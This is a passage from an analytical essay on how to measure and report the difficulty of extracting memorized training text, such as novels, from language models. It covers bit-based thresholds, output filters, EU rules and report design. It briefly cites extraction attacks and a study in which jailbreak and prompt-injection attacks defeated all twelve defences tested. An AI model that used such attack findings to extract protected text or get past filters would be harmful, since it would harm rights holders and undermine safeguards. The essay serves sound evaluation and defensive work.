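The 38-bit difference between the two calculations comes from the number of queries and passages, not from a stricter attitude to risk, since both allow one expected success. The provider handles 365,000 times as many queries as the attacker can send, which adds about 18 bits, and protects a million passages instead of one, which adds about 20.

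The 58-bit figure is extremely pessimistic because it treats every customer's query as the best possible attack on all million passages at once. Most customers aren't trying to extract anything, and a prompt that works for one novel rarely works for another. The table shows how much the figure depends on such assumptions.

| Who is querying, and what they are trying to extract | Level needed |
|---|---|
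| One attacker with $1,000, one passage, one expected success | 20 bits |
| The same attacker, held to a 1% chance of success | 27 bits |
| All users for a year, every query the best attack on every passage | 58 bits |
| All users for a year, every query the best attack on one passage | 38 bits |
| All users for a year, one query in a million the best attack on one passage | 18 bits |

The last row assumes that the other 999,999 queries have no chance of producing protected text, which is too optimistic. Even so, a realistic figure for the whole service could be lower than the figure for one determined attacker. The service-wide figure depends heavily on the share of queries that are extraction attempts. If that share rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, the provider would need about ten more bits. The provider can try to estimate the share from its logs, but an outsider can't.

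A 58-bit requirement could also fail a model that was never trained on the protected books. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* reports a highest probability of 10⁻¹⁶, or about 53 bits, for text a model hadn't seen. To raise such a passage to 58 bits, the developer would have to make the model worse at predicting ordinary prose, since there is no memorized copy to remove.

No one could verify 58 bits of extraction difficulty by sampling either, because that would take about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ failed queries per passage and cost roughly $1.1 quadrillion.

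A provider could therefore defend a 20-bit threshold as protection for one passage against one attacker with $1,000, but would find it much harder to defend either 20 or 58 bits as a general line between extractable and protected text.

### Why thresholds age

A threshold can become too low even if the model doesn't change, because extraction methods can improve. Lemley and Cooper think later methods are likely to extract more training data than today's, and note that their own work has already expanded what researchers can prove a model memorized. In 2023, one new kind of prompt raised the rate at which ChatGPT produced copied text about 150-fold. If a new prompt raised the probability of a particular passage by as much, the passage's security level would fall by about 7 bits.

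Cheaper queries have a similar effect. If the price fell from $0.001 to $0.0001 per query, the attacker's $1,000 would buy ten million queries, and the 20-bit threshold would have to rise to 23 bits. A provider can also make attacks harder by changing its interface, as OpenAI and Google did after the last-layer attack.

Customers may also be using a different model from the one that was tested. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit by Gao and others of nine companies that were serving Meta's Llama models in mid-2024. At 11 of the 31 access points tested, the outputs followed a different distribution from those of Meta's released weights. An extraction rate measured on Meta's weights might not apply to those 11.

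Output filters further complicate defending a threshold, because they can make text harder to obtain without removing it from the model. Suppose a model returns a passage half the time, and a filter catches 99.9% of the copies. Users then see the passage about once in 2,000 queries, which is a security level of 11 bits. If the filter stops working or someone steals the weights, the level drops to 1 bit. Reporting only the 11-bit figure would hide this risk.

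A filter can also reveal information. If it blocks any output that matches the training data, a block is evidence that the text was in the data. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Debenedetti and others showing that such side channels can invalidate privacy guarantees proved for the model alone.

The failure of related defences is another reason for caution. According to Zhou and colleagues, Nasr and others defeated all twelve defences they tested against jailbreaks and prompt injection, two ways of making a model disregard its instructions. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the original evaluations of most had reported success rates near zero. These results don't measure extraction directly, but a filter that relies on another model to recognize protected text may be vulnerable in the same way.

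A provider that publishes a threshold should also say when it will review that threshold. A new model version, a large price cut or a newly published attack would each be a good reason to repeat the test.

### Who should measure?

The provider is in the best position to measure extraction. It has the weights, so it can compute the probability of passages too rare to turn up in samples, and it knows what it used for training. But it also benefits from a high security level, and a weak test makes the level look higher. Tests tend to find less text when they use short prompts, greedy decoding, exact matching or few queries.

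A provider can get this result by following common practice, without intending to mislead. Hayes and colleagues warn that model-release reports based on greedy decoding could differ substantially from what users experience. In Zhou and colleagues' review, 64% of attack and measurement studies included a commercial service, compared with 30% of defence studies. Only five of 20 defences meant to keep models within their rules had been fully tested against an attacker who adapted to the defence. Limited access probably explains some of this, since academics can't install a defence in someone else's service, but the defences are still less thoroughly tested than the attacks.

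People who want to prove copying have the opposite incentive. They can find more of it by counting short matches or putting detailed summaries in the prompt, and they may have little reason to look for false positives. Cooper says clean negative controls for extraction are hard to run but feasible, especially for books.

An independent evaluator could avoid some of these problems without receiving the weights. The evaluator would choose the passages, prompts and controls, and the provider would run them and return the token probabilities. The evaluator should keep the test material secret beforehand, because a developer could otherwise train the model not to continue those passages. The evaluator would also need a way to confirm that the provider had run the same model it offers to customers.

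### What have regulators and providers adopted?

The copyright chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to an official standard for extraction. Companies that sign it promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way. They also promise to prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn users about such uses in the documentation.

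The chapter sets no maximum extraction rate and doesn't require signatories to run any test or publish results. Signatories must write a copyright policy, but the chapter only encourages them to publish a summary of it. They must also accept complaints from copyright holders and act on them within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is clearly unfounded or they have already answered an identical one from the same person. In practice, copyright holders may have to find the leaks themselves. Following the code also doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the EU's AI Act.

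Earlier drafts covered memorization in the model itself. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the second draft prescribed measures to avoid overfitting, which is when a model learns its training examples too closely, and the third replaced these with "reasonable efforts". The third draft aimed to reduce the risk that a model memorizes content "to the extent that it repeatedly produces copyright-infringing outputs", as quoted by Slaughter and May. A regulator might eventually have turned "repeatedly" into a number, but the final version dropped the provision. Communia (2025) confirms that no model-level measure on memorization remains.

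That change makes filters more attractive to providers, who could satisfy the final wording by blocking copied text at the output, even if the weights still contained all of it. This protects the public from most accidental copying, but the protection depends on the filter.

The EU's AI Office was due to start enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement could eventually give "appropriate and proportionate" a more precise meaning. The code allows for differences in company size, so the same extraction rate might be acceptable for a start-up but not for a large provider.

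Standards bodies have focused on naming risks. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations, including those from the US standards agency NIST, the International Organization for Standardization and the Chinese government. The security group OWASP, for instance, lists sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage among its top ten risks for language models. The AI Act requires adversarial testing of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. Zhou and colleagues mention no numerical limit on extraction in any of these documents, but they were comparing which risks each document covers, so they may have left out a limit that exists.

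According to Hayes and colleagues, developers routinely publish extraction rates in the technical reports that introduce new models, including Gemini, Gemma and Llama. These are usually average rates from the greedy test, so they can miss a heavily memorized book, such as *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B. Developers also don't commit in these reports to keeping the rate below any limit.

### What would a defensible report state?

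A useful report would let readers apply their own thresholds. A publisher and a privacy regulator might reach different conclusions from the same measurement, and both would need to know exactly what the tester did. The entries in this table are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | 10,000 passages of 50 tokens, chosen at random from 200 named novels |
| Criterion | No more than five token edits from the original |
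| Attacker | Supplies the preceding 50 tokens, sees only text, cannot change the temperature |
| Budget | 1,000 queries per passage, or $10,000 in total at $0.001 each |
| Result and interval | 12 passages extracted, or 0.12% (95% interval: 0.06% to 0.21%) |
| Controls | 10,000 passages from later novels by the same authors, none extracted |
| Date and system | November 2026, a dated model version, output filter on |

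The controls have to go through the same procedure as the targets. In this example, there were no successes among 10,000 controls, so the false-positive rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. This is well under the measured 0.12%, so false positives are unlikely to explain most of the result.

The entry for the attacker should also cover any search for a better prompt. If the tester tried 50 prompts and reported only the best, the budget should include the computing power and queries used on the other 49. Zhou and colleagues recommend giving the attacker full knowledge of the defence and reporting the computing power and queries used by attacks that adapt to it. Running the test with the filter on and then off would show how much of the protection comes from the filter, though usually only the provider could do this.

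The interval also treats the 10,000 passages as independent, but all 12 successes might come from one heavily memorized novel. The uncertainty about novels in general would then be much larger, and the average would be a poor estimate for that book. Listing the results by title would make this obvious.

Even a report this detailed supports a claim of only about 8 bits of protection for each of the 9,988 passages that didn't appear, which is what 1,000 failed queries establish by the rule of three. Testing all 10,000 passages to 20 bits would cost about $30 million.
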